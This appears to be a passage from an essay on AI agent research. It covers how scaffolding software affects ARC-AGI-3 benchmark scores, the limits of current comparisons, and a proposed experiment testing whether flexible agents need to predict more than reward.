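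The software around a model can matter as much as its training. The adapter added 48 points to Gemini 4 Argon's score without changing the model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol from keeping its reasoning between moves and condensing long histories. But software written for particular games can be misleading. One such program raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game and left it at 0% on another.

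ARC-AGI-3 also doesn't test whether a system can learn for months without losing old skills, because what a model learns in one game doesn't have to help it in the next. *Continual-ARC* (2026) aims to measure how systems acquire skills over a working lifetime.

### The comparison that is missing

The comparisons so far change several things at once. Atari agents and language models differ in training signal, but also in size, network design, the amount and variety of their experience, and whether they have an input for goals. The DreamerV3 experiments came closest to isolating the signal by blocking either reward or image reconstruction from shaping the same world model. But they measured how well the agents did at the tasks they had trained on, not how flexible they were.

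A better experiment would start with three identical networks, each with a memory and an input for the current goal. They would train in thousands of simulated kitchens with different layouts, rules and goals. The first network would learn a model of its world only from reward and value, as MuZero does. The second would learn its model by predicting what it sees, and the third would do both. All three would plan the same way, so any difference in behaviour would come from what they had learned.

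The networks would also need the same experience. The researchers could record everything the reward-trained network saw and did, and train the others on that record. But a reward-seeking agent may collect data that suit its own kind of training, or neglect parts of the kitchen that a predictor would learn from, so each network should in turn collect the data for all three. The researchers would have to compare the networks at equal performance on familiar tasks, because a network that has learned little can't get much worse when the task changes.

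The researchers would then change the rules, give the networks goals that had never appeared in training, and teach them a hundred new tasks in a row while retesting the old ones. The unfamiliar goals would be the hardest test for the reward-only network, which might never have learned where broken plates end up. If it caught up after training on enough different goals, the sole-signal claim would have much better support than it has now. If it still did worse however many goals the researchers added, that would be good evidence that flexible agents need to predict more than reward.
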